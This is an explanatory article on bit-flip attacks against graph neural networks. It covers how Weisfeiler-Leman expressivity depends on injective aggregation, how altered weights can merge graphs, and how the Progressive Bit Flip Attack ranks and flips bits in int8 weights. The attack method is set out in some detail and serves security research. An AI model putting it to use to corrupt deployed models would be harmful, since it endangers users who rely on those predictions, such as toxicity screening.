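# Attacks that stop graph neural networks from telling graphs apart by breaking the injectivity of their aggregation layers

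## How message-passing networks tell graphs apart, and why injectivity matters

A graph neural network is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of a finite set of nodes and a set of edges that each join two nodes. Molecules can be represented as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can social networks and citation records. Nodes often have features, such as an atom's chemical element. Graph neural networks are typically used to predict things like whether a molecule is toxic or which research field a scientist's collaboration network belongs to.

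The network can produce different outputs for two molecules only if it keeps them distinct at every step from input to output. Whether it does depends on its architecture and its weights, which are learned in training and stored in memory. An attacker who alters a few of those weights, or edits the graph itself, can make the network compute the same output for graphs that should have different ones.

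### Isomorphism and the WL test

Two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their nodes. Formally, G and H are isomorphic if there is a one-to-one matching φ between their nodes such that {u, v} is an edge of G exactly when {φ(u), φ(v)} is an edge of H. If the nodes have labels, φ must also preserve them. A graph neural network should return the same output for isomorphic graphs, since the order in which a file lists a molecule's atoms, for example, has no chemical meaning. Separating non-isomorphic graphs is harder, and a network's capacity to do so is called its expressivity.

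A node's neighbours have no order, but repetition matters because a carbon atom with two hydrogen neighbours is different from one with three. The neighbours therefore form a multiset, an unordered collection that can contain repeated elements, such as {{a, a, b}}. A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. Two different inputs that do get the same output form a collision.

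Deciding isomorphism exactly is hard in general, so researchers measure expressivity against a faster procedure from 1968, the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test. The test runs on two graphs in parallel. All nodes start with the same colour, or with their labels if they have any. In each round, every node gets a new colour based on its own colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours. The recolouring rule is injective, so different combinations always produce different new colours. If the two graphs ever differ in how many nodes have a given colour, they are not isomorphic. If recolouring stops splitting groups of same-coloured nodes before that happens, the test is inconclusive.

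Take a path of five nodes, a–b–c–d–e. The colours develop as follows, with the combination that produced each colour in brackets.

| Round | Ends a and e | Nodes b and d | Middle c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 (from 1, {{1}}) | 3 (from 1, {{1, 1}}) | 3 (from 1, {{1, 1}}) |
| 2 | 4 (from 2, {{3}}) | 5 (from 3, {{2, 3}}) | 6 (from 3, {{3, 3}}) |

A third round splits nothing further, so the colouring is stable. A graph made of one triangle and one separate edge has five nodes and four edges, like the path, and after round 1 both graphs have two nodes of colour 2 and three of colour 3. Round 2 separates them. The two nodes of the lone edge have colour 2 and a neighbour of colour 2, a combination that occurs nowhere in the path, so they receive a new colour 7. The triangle's three nodes all receive colour 6, which only one node in the path has.

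The test cannot tell a hexagon from two separate triangles, although one graph is connected and the other is not. Both graphs have six nodes, and every node has exactly two neighbours. In round 1, every node in both graphs has colour 1 and neighbours {{1, 1}}, so all the nodes get the same new colour. The same happens in every later round, so the test ends with six nodes of one colour in each graph. More generally, Morris, Lipman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* that the test cannot separate any two regular graphs (graphs in which all nodes have equally many neighbours) with the same number of nodes and the same number of neighbours per node. The hexagon and two triangles are still a standard example, and *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler–Leman* (2026) uses them to check that a stronger test really is stronger.

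If a classifier must detect triangles but cannot separate two graphs, only one of which contains a triangle, it must get one of the two wrong. Zopf (2022) therefore puts the maximum accuracy on such a pair at 50% in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*. But non-isomorphic graphs that the 1-WL test cannot separate are rare. The test separates all non-isomorphic trees. In a random graph with n nodes, it gives every node a different colour after two rounds with probability above 1 − (1/n)^(1/7), a result from 1980 that Morris and colleagues recount.

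### Message passing and unfolding trees

Most graph neural networks in use are message-passing networks, and their layers closely resemble the rounds of the WL test. Each node v holds a vector h_v, at first its features. A layer updates that vector in two steps:

a_v = AGGREGATE({{h_u : u a neighbour of v}})

h_v (new) = COMBINE(h_v, a_v)

Aggregation turns the multiset of the neighbours' vectors into one vector, for example by sum, mean or maximum. The combining step merges the result with the node's own vector. After k layers, h_v can depend on anything within k steps of v. To classify a whole graph, a readout function turns the multiset of all node vectors into a single vector for the graph, which an ordinary classifier takes as input.

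The architecture that matters most for what follows is the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN, which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, designed to match the WL test. Its update is

h_v (new) = MLP((1 + ε) · h_v + Σ h_u)

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small stack of fully connected layers, and it contains nearly all the weights that an attacker would want to change. The readout sums the node vectors of each layer separately and joins the sums end to end, so information from early layers reaches the classifier directly.

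The number ε distinguishes a node's own vector from those of its neighbours. With ε = 0, a node with vector x and a single neighbour y receives the same sum, x + y, as a node with vector y and a single neighbour x. For suitably encoded features, any irrational ε prevents this. In practice, ε seems to make little difference. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, networks with ε fixed at zero fitted the training data as well as those that learned it, and did slightly better on test data.

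The information a layered network can gather about a node can be pictured as an unfolding tree. Its root is the node, the root's children are the node's neighbours, their children are the neighbours' neighbours, and so on to a chosen depth. Each node's children include the neighbour it was reached from, so the root appears again among its own grandchildren. In the five-node path, the middle node c has the children b and d. Node b has the children a and c, and d has the children c and e. To depth 2, the tree of c is therefore a root with two children, each of which has two children. A node of a triangle has the same tree to depth 2, which is why both had colour 6 after round 2. The trees differ at depth 3, because a has only one neighbour while every node of the triangle has two.

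Two nodes have the same WL colour after k rounds if and only if their unfolding trees of depth k are isomorphic. Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2023) build their attack on this lemma in *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips*. *On the approximation capability of GNNs in node classification/regression tasks* (2021) states the corresponding result for networks, that the nodes such a network cannot distinguish are those with equal unfolding trees. The test cannot tell the hexagon from the two triangles because every node in either graph unfolds into a tree that branches in two at every level, forever. An attacker can use the trees as a list of targets, since they are the inputs that a layer must keep apart if the network is to match the test.

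### What sum, mean and maximum merge

A layer cannot distinguish between neighborhoods that its aggregation function maps to the same output, and common aggregation functions differ considerably in which neighborhoods they can tell apart. Examples with small numbers show where each function fails.

| Two multisets | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {{1, 3}} and {{1, 1, 3, 3}} | 4 and 8 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
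| {{1, 2}} and {{1, 2, 2}} | 3 and 5 | 1.5 and 1.67 | 2 and 2 |
| {{1, 3}} and {{2, 2}} | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 2 |

The mean preserves the proportions of the values but not how many there are, and the maximum ignores repeated values. The plain sum avoids collisions in the first two rows but has one in the third, so it is not injective by itself either.

The sum can be made injective, though, by encoding the elements before adding them. Xu and colleagues' proof numbers the possible elements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and replaces element number z by N^(−z), where N exceeds the size of any multiset that can occur. With N = 10, the element 1 becomes 0.1, 2 becomes 0.01 and 3 becomes 0.001. Then {{1, 3}} sums to 0.101 and {{2, 2}} to 0.02. Each decimal place counts how often one element occurs, and since no count reaches ten, no digit carries and the multiset can be recovered from the sum. The same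 encoding does not make the mean or the maximum injective. The mean is 0.0505 for both {{1, 3}} and {{1, 1, 3, 3}}, and the maximum is 0.1 for both {{1, 2}} and {{1, 2, 2}}.

A trained GIN has no such table of decimals, so its MLPs have to learn an encoding that does the same job, which they can do only if they are expressive enough. For example, a single linear layer with no bias term, followed by a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), cannot distinguish {{1, 1, 1, 1, 1}} from {{2, 3}}. After summing, both give 5w if the weight w is positive and 0 otherwise. The injectivity of the aggregation therefore depends on the MLP weights, and an attacker who can change those weights can break it without changing the summation.

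The construction assumes that features come from a countable set, such as chemical elements. For arbitrary real-valued features, a single sum is not enough. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) cites a result that injectivity then requires as many different aggregators as the node has neighbours.

Outside such toy cases, the choice of aggregator greatly affects accuracy on some datasets but not on all. Xu and colleagues trained networks to classify discussion threads from Reddit, giving every node the same feature so that only the structure of the thread carried information. Networks with sum aggregation reached 92.4% test accuracy on a two-class task and 57.5% on a five-class task. Networks with mean aggregation scored 50.0% and 20.0%, no better than guessing, because the mean of identical vectors is the same vector however many neighbours a node has. On a set of protein graphs with labelled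 nodes, however, sum, mean and maximum aggregation scored 76.2%, 75.5% and 76.0%, all within each other's margin of error. Collisions are possible in principle on those graphs too, but they had little effect on accuracy.

### The sufficiency theorem

Xu and colleagues proved that a network with enough layers gives different outputs for any two graphs that the WL test separates, provided that the readout and every layer's aggregation and combining steps are injective.

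The proof shows by induction over layers that, at every layer, some injective function maps each node's WL colour to its vector. This holds at the start, where colours and vectors both come from the same features. Suppose it holds after k − 1 layers. Layer k receives a node's own vector and the multiset of its neighbours' vectors, and because the map is injective, these determine the node's colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours. Layer k is also injective, so nodes with different combinations of colours get different vectors. The WL test also gives different combinations different new colours, so new colours and new vectors correspond one to one, and the claim holds for layer k. When the test gives two graphs different multisets of colours, their multisets of vectors also differ, and an injective readout maps these to different outputs.

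Even without injectivity, nodes of equal colour always get equal vectors, whatever the weights are. So no message-passing network of this kind can separate two graphs that the WL test does not. The weights determine how many of the pairs of graphs separated by the WL test a given network can also separate, and an attack on the weights can reduce that number.

The injectivity condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack that causes a collision in one layer does not prove that the whole network has become worse at telling graphs apart. The theorem also covers only whether outputs differ, not by how much. Two graphs whose vectors differ only in the seventh decimal place count as separated, although a classifier with rounded arithmetic may well treat them alike. Xu and colleagues left it to later work to determine how close together such vectors lie. Kummer and colleagues remark that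 it is also poorly understood how much depth, width and numerical precision an MLP needs to learn an injective function.

### How much separation is worth

Real datasets contain few pairs like the hexagon and the two triangles, which the WL test cannot tell apart. Zopf ran the test on eleven standard collections of graphs and counted how many of the non-isomorphic graphs in each it could tell from all the others. After one round, the share was above 94% in ten of the eleven and 100% in eight. The exception was MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds, where the share was 32% after one round, 93% after two and 96% after three. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023) similarly found that all or almost all non-isomorphic instances were distinct within three rounds. A GIN that matches the WL test therefore has a great deal of separating power to lose.

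Losing injectivity does not necessarily lower accuracy. Zopf also computed the best accuracy that any deterministic model could reach if it had to give the same answer for all graphs with the same colouring. For MUTAG after one round this ceiling was 95.7%, even though the test had told apart only a third of the graphs. The graphs it merged mostly belonged to the same class, and merging those does no harm because a classifier should give them the same label. *On the Relationship Between Robustness and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Kummer, Gansterer and Kriege, 2025) states that a model must at least separate non-isomorphic graphs from different classes to solve a classification task.

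So a network must be expressive enough to tell apart graphs with different labels, but this does not guarantee good predictions on new data. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, note that simple message-passing networks can separate all graphs in widely used datasets, yet their accuracy is far from perfect. In an artificial task where the label depended on the number of cycles in a graph, moderately expressive networks had the lowest test error and the most expressive ones overfitted. The same group also replaced more and more of the labels in three real datasets with random ones. Training error still fell to zero, because the networks could tell the graphs apart and memorise their labels, but test error rose sharply.

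Fine separation of graphs should matter most in chemistry. Kummer (2025), in *From Bit Flips to Lottery Tickets*, gives the example of activity cliffs, where molecules with nearly identical structures differ greatly in potency against the same protein. A network that cannot tell two such molecules apart may classify a toxic compound as safe. But Kummer concedes that the practical effect of expressivity on prediction quality is not entirely clear. A drop in accuracy after an attack is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the attack worked by destroying injectivity.

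### What an attacker can change

An attacker can change the graphs or the weights. Attacks on the graphs add or delete edges, alter node features or inject new nodes. Making these changes before training is called poisoning, and it causes the network to learn faulty weights. An attack on the graphs given to an already trained network is called evasion. Evasion does not change the function the network computes, so it cannot create a collision. It can at most alter a graph so that an existing collision affects it.

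A bit flip attack changes chosen bits of a model's stored weights while the model is in use, by disturbing the memory chips that hold them. The input is unchanged, but the attack alters the function the model applies to every later graph and can produce collisions that training had avoided. How much a single flip can do depends on the weight's storage format.

The standard 32-bit floating-point format uses one bit for the sign S, eight for an exponent E and 23 for the digits M, and the value is (−1)^S × 1.M × 2^(E − 127). The weight 0.37 equals 1.48 × 2^(−2), so its exponent field holds 125. Flipping the top bit of that field changes it to 253, and the weight becomes about 1.3 × 10^38. One weight that large overwhelms everything else the network computes, but the attack is crude, and a simple check for extremely large weights would find it.

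Many deployed networks instead use int8 quantisation, which saves memory and energy by representing each weight as an 8-bit integer times a scale factor s. Quantisation divides the weight by s, rounds to the nearest integer and clips the result to the permitted range. With s = 0.01, the weight 0.37 becomes the integer 37, or 00100101 in binary. In the usual two's complement notation, the eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the top bit of 37 gives 10100101, which is −128 + 37 = −91, so the weight becomes −0.91. This change of 128 in the integer is the largest that a single flip can cause. The new weight is still within the range of ordinary weights, so a check on size alone may miss it.

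Because of this bound, quantised networks withstand random flips much better than floating-point ones, and Kummer and colleagues chose them as the harder target. A bounded change in the right place can still destroy a distinction. Suppose a layer with a single output multiplies a marker for carbon by the stored integer 67 and a marker for nitrogen by 3. In binary these are 01000011 and 00000011. A single flip of the bit worth 64 turns the 67 into 3, so carbon and nitrogen collide even though no weight looks unusual. Real layers have many outputs, and another of them may still distinguish the two elements.

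## A network whose first layer merges nodes and whose output does not

A collision in one layer can disappear before the output, because each message-passing layer sums over every node's neighbours again and can separate two nodes that the previous layer merged. A graph with four nodes is enough to show this.

In this example, the graph is a triangle a, b, c with a fourth node d attached to a. Every node starts with the feature 1. The network is a GIN with ε = 0, so each layer adds a node's own number to those of its neighbours and passes the sum z to an MLP. In the intact network, both MLPs return z unchanged. Layer 1 then gives 4 for a, 3 for b and c, and 2 for d. These values group the nodes as the WL colours do, and the WL grouping is already stable after one round.

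Suppose flipped bits have turned the first MLP into min(z, 3), which a small MLP can compute as 3 − ReLU(3 − z). Layer 1 then outputs 3, 3, 3 and 2, so a merges with b and c. The second layer is intact.

| Node | Sum in layer 1 | Output of damaged layer 1 | Sum in layer 2 | Sum in layer 2, intact network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 12 |
| b and c | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 10 |
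| d | 2 | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 6 |

Layer 2 restores the WL classes. Nodes a and b enter it with the same number, but the layer adds up four numbers for a and only three for b. Because these numbers are equal, each sum still depends on how many there are, which is the information layer 1 had erased.

The values have changed, though. A classifier trained on the intact network might have learned that a value above 11.5 marks a node with three neighbours, and it would now miss node a. This can lower accuracy even though the network still separates everything it did before.

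Whole graphs can merge and separate in the same way. The next table lists all six connected four-node graphs, using a readout that sums the node values.

| Graph | Output of damaged layer 1 | Total | Output of layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 10 | 5, 8, 8, 5 | 26 |
| Star | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 9 | 9, 5, 5, 5 | 24 |
| Triangle with attached node | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 11 | 11, 9, 9, 5 | 34 |
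| Square | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 36 |
| Square with one diagonal | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 12, 12, 9, 9 | 42 |
| All four nodes joined | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 |

The last three graphs are indistinguishable after layer 1, but all six totals differ after layer 2. Kummer and colleagues illustrate this effect by drawing two two-layer networks. One has a non-injective first layer and a coarser colouring after it, but both end in the WL colouring. This observation led them to aim the Injectivity Bit Flip Attack at the whole network.

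### How many rounds survive

*Let's Agree to Degree* (Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez, 2020) defines one labelling of the nodes as coarser than another if any two nodes that share a label in the second also share one in the first. Two labellings are equivalent if each is coarser than the other. Let C(t) be the WL colouring after t rounds, starting with all nodes the same colour. Each round can only refine the previous colouring, so C(t) is always coarser than C(t + 1) in this sense.

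Suppose layer j of a k-layer network gives every node the same nonzero vector c, and all later layers are injective on the inputs they receive. Then the final node vectors are equivalent to C(k − j).

The proof uses the same induction as the sufficiency theorem but starts at layer j instead of at the input. After layer j, all nodes have the same vector, just as they all have the same colour in C(0). Each of the remaining k − j layers is injective, so it matches one more WL round.

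A GIN sums the vectors of a node and its neighbours, so a node with d neighbours receives (1 + ε + d) · c. The vector c must be nonzero for nodes with different numbers of neighbours to receive different sums.

On graphs without node labels, an intact and fully expressive network would have reached C(k). The constant layer therefore leaves the final classes unchanged exactly when C(k − j) is equivalent to C(k), which means the colouring was already stable after k − j rounds.

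Comparing labellings extends the rule to layers such as min(z, 3), which merge only some nodes. If one labelling is at least as fine as another, it remains so after both go through an injective round, because two nodes that agree in the finer labels, their own and their neighbours', also agree in the coarser ones. Any output of layer j is at least as fine as a uniform labelling, so the final vectors are at least as fine as C(k − j), provided that the later layers are injective on the inputs they now receive. In the four-node example, C(1) and C(2) coincide, which is why the classes reappeared.

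The colourings have to cover the nodes of all graphs in a dataset together. For example, suppose one graph consists of two separate four-node paths, and another consists of a square and two separate edges. Both have four nodes with one neighbour and four with two, and the colouring of each graph alone is stable after one round. The colourings of the two graphs first differ in round 2, because a node with one neighbour is attached to a node with two in the first graph and to another node with one in the second. A two-layer network with a constant first layer gives both graphs the same multiset of vectors, even though it loses no distinction between nodes of the same graph.

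The assumption that the later layers are injective has some theoretical support. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023) proves that message-passing networks with random weights match the WL test, even with one number per node, if their activation functions are analytic and not polynomial, like the sigmoid. In a check on 600 graphs, networks with three such functions matched the test, while networks with three piecewise linear functions, the family that includes ReLU, were sometimes weaker when nodes had few features. The proof gives no bound on the number of bits that separation needs in floating-point arithmetic, so it does not establish whether the assumption holds for int8 weights.

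A GIN with ε = 0 does not always distinguish a node's own vector from its neighbours' vectors, but Xu and colleagues describe the graphs where this matters as somewhat contrived. None of the small graphs above is one of them.

### Graphs with no round to spare

In the five-node path a–b–c–d–e, separating the middle node from its neighbours takes two rounds, so a two-layer network has no extra layer. The intact network outputs 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. If layer 1 instead outputs 1 at every node, layer 2 outputs 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, and the middle node has the same value as its neighbours. Adding a third layer to the damaged network gives 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, which separates the middle node again.

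Kiefer and McKay (2020), in *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement*, show that a path of n nodes needs (n − 1)/2 rounds of colour refinement, rounded down, because information about the ends moves inward one step per round. A five-layer network can therefore lose its first layer without harm on a path of nine nodes, which needs four rounds, but not on a path of eleven, which needs five.

They prove that infinitely many graphs need n − 1 rounds, the most possible. Each round on such a graph splits one class in two, so k intact layers (with k below n) produce k + 1 classes. Making layer j constant reduces this to k − j + 1. The worst case for telling two graphs apart is slightly milder. Kiefer and de Mel (2025), in *A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement*, prove that for n of at least 3, no pair of graphs with at most n nodes first differs after n − 1 rounds. Some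 pairs do need at least n − 8√n rounds.

Typical graphs are far from these extremes. A large random graph almost surely needs two rounds, so a five-layer network could lose any of its first three layers without harm. *Gradual Weisfeiler-Leman* (2022) reports that most of the standard datasets for which the check finished reach the stable colouring after very few rounds, with the chemical dataset NCI1 as an exception. In Zopf's counts, too, one round already identified nearly all graphs in most collections. But such counts can start from node labels, which a constant layer erases, so they are optimistic for molecules.

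Some architectures can make up for one lost round. Geerts and his co-authors show that networks whose messages depend on node degrees can be one step ahead of the WL test, which distinguishes nodes by degree only after its first round. One widely used example is the Graph Convolutional Network, or GCN. In its original form, it counts each node as its own neighbour and weights the contribution of neighbour u to node v by 1/√((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)), where d is the degree. If every node of the five-node path holds 1, one such summation gives about 0.91 at the ends, 1.07 at b and d, and 1 in the middle, so the path needs no third layer. The GCN is still not a safer choice overall, because Geerts and colleagues also prove that it cannot simulate the WL test in general without an extra parameter that weighs a node's own features against those of its neighbours.

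### Damage that message passing cannot undo

A constant first layer, which gives every node the same vector, erases the node labels, so later layers can recover only the graph's structure. Carbon monoxide and molecular nitrogen, for example, both consist of two joined atoms, so every later layer computes the same values for both. Only a readout that also uses the initial features can still separate them.

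An all-zero layer does more harm than a nonzero constant layer. The next layer receives zero at every node, however many neighbours the node has, so it computes MLP(0) everywhere. If that value is nonzero, for instance because the MLP has bias terms, layer j + 1 acts as a constant layer and k − j − 1 rounds survive instead of k − j. If MLP(0) is zero in every later layer, the zeros persist to the end and nothing survives. This matters in practice because changed signs can drive a ReLU layer to zero.

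If the first layer gives every node the same vector, even a nonzero one, later layers that take a mean or maximum can't tell the nodes apart, because the mean or maximum of identical vectors is that same vector. Xu and colleagues point out that a mean can in principle recover the sum if the input features include node degrees, but a constant layer overwrites those too. If the first layer merges only some of the nodes, a later mean can still separate them. In the four-node example, where the first layer outputs 3, 3, 3 and 2, averaging each node with its neighbours gives 2.75 for a, 3 for b and c, and 2.5 for d, which separates the three classes.

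No message passing follows the last layer, so nodes that collide there cannot be separated again. Suppose that in the four-node example the first layer is intact and the damage turns the second MLP into min(z, 10). The outputs 12, 10, 10, 6 become 10, 10, 10, 6, which merges a with b and c. The total falls from 38 to 36, the same as for the square, whose nodes all have the value 9, so a sum over the last layer now merges the two graphs as well. In their 2025 paper on robustness and expressivity, Kummer and colleagues note that the last layer is the only one in which a loss of injectivity guarantees a loss of expressivity.

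Damage to one layer can also merge nodes in the next layer without merging any in its own. Suppose bit flips change a bias so that the first MLP returns z − 2. Its outputs are 2 for a, 1 for b and c, and 0 for d, so the WL classes remain distinct. In layer 2, whose weights are unchanged, a receives 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4 and b receives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The two nodes merge because d now contributes nothing to the sum. Each MLP in a GIN must also encode its outputs so that the next layer's sum is injective, and the damaged MLP no longer does this. A third layer would separate the nodes again, with sums of 14 for a, 12 for b and c, and 6 for d.

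Inspecting an altered layer by itself is not enough to tell whether the network has become less expressive. Applying min(z, 3) makes layer 1 non-injective, but the two-layer network remains as expressive as before on this graph. The same network becomes less expressive with z − 2, even though layer 1 is still injective.

### Which inputs a layer has to keep apart

The sufficiency theorem requires layers that are injective on all multisets of bounded size. Kummer and colleagues weaken this requirement in Proposition 3.3 of their paper on the Injectivity Bit Flip Attack. For unlabelled graphs, let J(0) contain only the uniform starting feature, and let J(i) contain every vector that layer i outputs when the node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors all come from J(i − 1). Suppose each layer i, up to layer k, gives different outputs for different pairs of an own vector and a neighbour multiset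 drawn from J(i − 1). They prove that two nodes then have equal vectors after layer k exactly when they have equal WL colours after k rounds. The proof matches the vectors in J(i) one to one with the unfolding trees of depth i.

How a layer treats inputs it never receives is therefore irrelevant. The first layer of a GIN with ε = 0 and uniform feature 1 receives 1 + d at a node with d neighbours. The function z² is not injective on the real numbers, since it maps both 2 and −2 to 4, but it keeps all possible degrees apart because 1 + d is never negative.

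Even this condition is broader than necessary, because it covers every combination of vectors in J(i − 1), and many of these never occur. In layer 2, for example, it includes a pair in which a node's own vector encodes three neighbours but its multiset contains only one, which is impossible in any graph. The induction in the proof compares only pairs that belong to actual nodes, so injectivity matters at most on inputs that represent real unfolding trees.

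A fixed dataset narrows the domain further, to the inputs that occur in it. The degrees in the four-node example are 1, 2 and 3, so a first layer that computed min(z, 4) would change nothing there, although it merges all degrees from 3 upwards. Kummer and colleagues (2025) observe that the number of different inputs a layer receives on a dataset cannot exceed the number of WL colours in that dataset, and that a weight matrix without full rank can still keep those inputs apart. For example, if the inputs are counts of carbon and nitrogen neighbours and only (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) occur, a single output with weights 1 and 2 gives 1, 2 and 3. The input (2, 0) would give the same value as (0, 1), but it does not occur.

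Even on the inputs that do occur, injectivity is sufficient but not necessary. The layer min(z, 3) merges 3 and 4, which both occur in the four-node example, but the next layer separates the nodes again. A collision can be harmless either because the colliding inputs never occur together or because later layers undo it. An attacker who searches for non-injective layers would have to rule out both possibilities.

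### The readout

Proposition 3.5 extends the argument to whole graphs. If the node vectors after layer k match the WL colours and the readout is injective on multisets of those vectors, the network gives two graphs equal outputs exactly when the WL test gives them equal multisets of colours after k rounds. This follows by the same reasoning as the last step of the sufficiency theorem's proof.

Injectivity is again sufficient but not necessary, because not every multiset can come from a graph. After one round, for example, a node's colour records its degree. A readout that merged the degree multisets {{1, 2, 2}} and {{2, 2, 2}} would not be injective, but this would do no harm. The degrees in a graph always add up to an even number, so no graph has the degrees 1, 2 and 2.

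Whether a readout can still tell graphs apart after a layer merges nodes depends on which layers it uses. A last-layer readout uses only the final node vectors, while GIN's readout concatenates the sums from all layers, including the initial features. Suppose that, for the six graphs with four nodes, the first MLP outputs z² and the last layer outputs the same constant at every node. A last-layer readout then gives the same total for all six graphs. GIN's readout also includes the layer 1 totals, which are 26, 28, 38, 36, 50 and 64 in the order of the table, so it still separates every pair.

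If a five-layer network has a single constant layer and everything else is injective, the rule above gives the number of WL rounds that remain on unlabelled graphs.

| Constant layer | Last-layer readout | Readout that joins all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |

If an attack damages layer j of a k-layer network with the joined readout, the layers before it contribute j − 1 rounds, the layers after it contribute k − j, and only the larger number counts. The best single layer to attack is therefore the middle one, which still leaves two rounds intact, whereas with a last-layer readout it is the last.

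Labelled graphs are harder to tell apart in this case. The earlier layers still carry labels but the later ones carry only structure, so the separate sums do not show which label belongs to which position. For example, compare nitrous oxide, a chain N–N–O, with a hypothetical chain N–O–N. If the first layer is constant, the initial features of both chains give two nitrogens and one oxygen, and the later layers encode both as a path of three nodes. The joined readout therefore merges the two chains. An intact first layer would have separated them, because the oxygen has one neighbour in the first chain and two in the second.

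The classifier after the readout must also be able to use the surviving information. Its weights are fixed and were learned when all the sums were intact. If a damaged layer produces unusually large values, they may outweigh the sums from the undamaged layers and make the prediction wrong, even though a retrained classifier could still get it right.

### What an attacker has to achieve

To stop a network from distinguishing graphs by their structure, an attacker has to make it give the same output for graphs that the task requires it to separate. Breaking the injectivity of one early layer is often not enough, because a deep network has more rounds of aggregation than it needs to tell most graphs apart.

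If the readout uses only the last layer, the attacker only has to make that layer constant, but if it joins all layers, the attacker has to interrupt the sequence of rounds in several places. In a five-layer network on unlabelled graphs, making layers 2 and 4 constant leaves only single, separate rounds of aggregation, so the readout can only count degrees. To hide the degrees too, the attacker has to damage every layer, and even then the sum of the initial features reveals the number of nodes. The attacker can instead target the classifier behind the readout, where a collision does not depend on aggregation.

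Kummer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and choose their bit flips by the effect on the final output instead of testing layers for injectivity. In their experiments on five-layer GINs, the flips fell in at least four layers. This spread would be expected if the attack has to keep later layers from repairing a merge. But a search guided by the final output may also select flips that only shift the values reaching the classifier, which can ruin predictions without merging any graphs.

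## The Injectivity Bit Flip Attack on quantised networks

Bit flip attacks come from image recognition research, where most later attacks build on the Progressive Bit Flip Attack (PBFA) of 2019. PBFA searches for the flips that most increase a network's classification loss. Before designing their own attack, Kummer and colleagues tested PBFA on four int8-quantised graph networks and compared it with random flips. The scores are means of ten runs.

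| Network and dataset | Clean score | PBFA flips | Score after PBFA | Random flips | Score after random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN on Cora | 0.77 | 9 | 0.12 | 63 | 0.74 |
| GAT on CiteSeer | 0.58 | 10 | 0.14 | 63 | 0.48 |
| GIN on ogbg-molhiv | 0.71 | 953 | 0.50 | 953 | 0.53 |
| GIN on ogbg-moltoxcast | 0.58 | 2,662 | 0.57 | 2,662 | 0.58 |

Cora and CiteSeer are citation networks. The model assigns each paper to one of seven fields in Cora and one of six in CiteSeer, and the score is its accuracy, so guessing would give 0.14 and 0.17. GAT, the Graph Attention Network, is a message-passing network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The other two datasets contain molecules, and the model predicts whether each one inhibits HIV in ogbg-molhiv and 617 properties related to toxicity in ogbg-moltoxcast. The score for these is the AUROC, the probability that the model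 ranks a randomly chosen positive molecule above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give 0.5.

PBFA reduced both citation models to random guessing with nine or ten flips. It needed 953 flips to do the same to the GIN on ogbg-molhiv, and the same number of random flips did almost as much damage. On ogbg-moltoxcast, even 2,662 flips had little effect. Kummer and colleagues concluded that GINs trained on tasks that depend on graph structure resist PBFA. They argue that size alone cannot explain this, since the GIN for ogbg-molhiv has about nine times as many bits as the GCN for Cora (15.1 million against 1.6 million) but needed about a hundred times as many flips.

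The comparison does not isolate the cause, however. The citation models classify nodes and the molecular models classify whole graphs, but they also differ in architecture and metric. The ogbg-moltoxcast model's AUROC also could not fall far before reaching chance, because it was only 0.08 above chance before the attack. Kummer and colleagues cite a possible reason unrelated to graphs. Hector and colleagues had found that MLPs, which make up most of a GIN, withstand PBFA better than convolutional networks, whose filters reuse the same weights across an image.

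### How PBFA finds its bits

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, designed PBFA for quantised networks, in which random flips achieve little. The attack starts from gradients. The gradient of the loss L with respect to a weight w tells how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. A quantised weight is the scale factor s times a sum over its bits, each multiplied by what it is worth, so the gradient for a single bit follows directly:

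∂L/∂b = s · (value of the bit) · ∂L/∂w

Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 should raise the loss if the bit's gradient is positive, and flipping it from 1 to 0 should raise the loss if the gradient is negative. The attack does not flip a bit that already has the value that favours a higher loss.

The weight 0.37 from the earlier example has s = 0.01 and is stored as the integer 37, or 00100101. If ∂L/∂w is −2, the loss rises when the weight falls. The top bit is worth −128, so its gradient is 0.01 · (−128) · (−2) = 2.56. This bit is 0, so the attack can flip it to 1, which changes the weight to −0.91. If ∂L/∂w were +2 instead, the top bit's gradient would be −2.56 and the attack would leave it at 0. The best remaining choice would be the bit worth 64, which would have the gradient 1.28, and flipping it would raise the weight to 1.01. The high bits of weights with large gradients dominate the ranking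 because each bit's gradient is the weight's gradient multiplied by s and the bit's value.

In each round, the search runs a batch of inputs through the network and ranks the bits within each layer by the size of their gradients. It flips the highest-ranked bit in each layer in turn, measures the resulting loss and restores the bit. It then makes the flip with the highest loss permanent, and the next round starts from the damaged network. The search measures the loss directly because gradients predict the effect of small changes, whereas flipping a bit can change the stored integer by 128.

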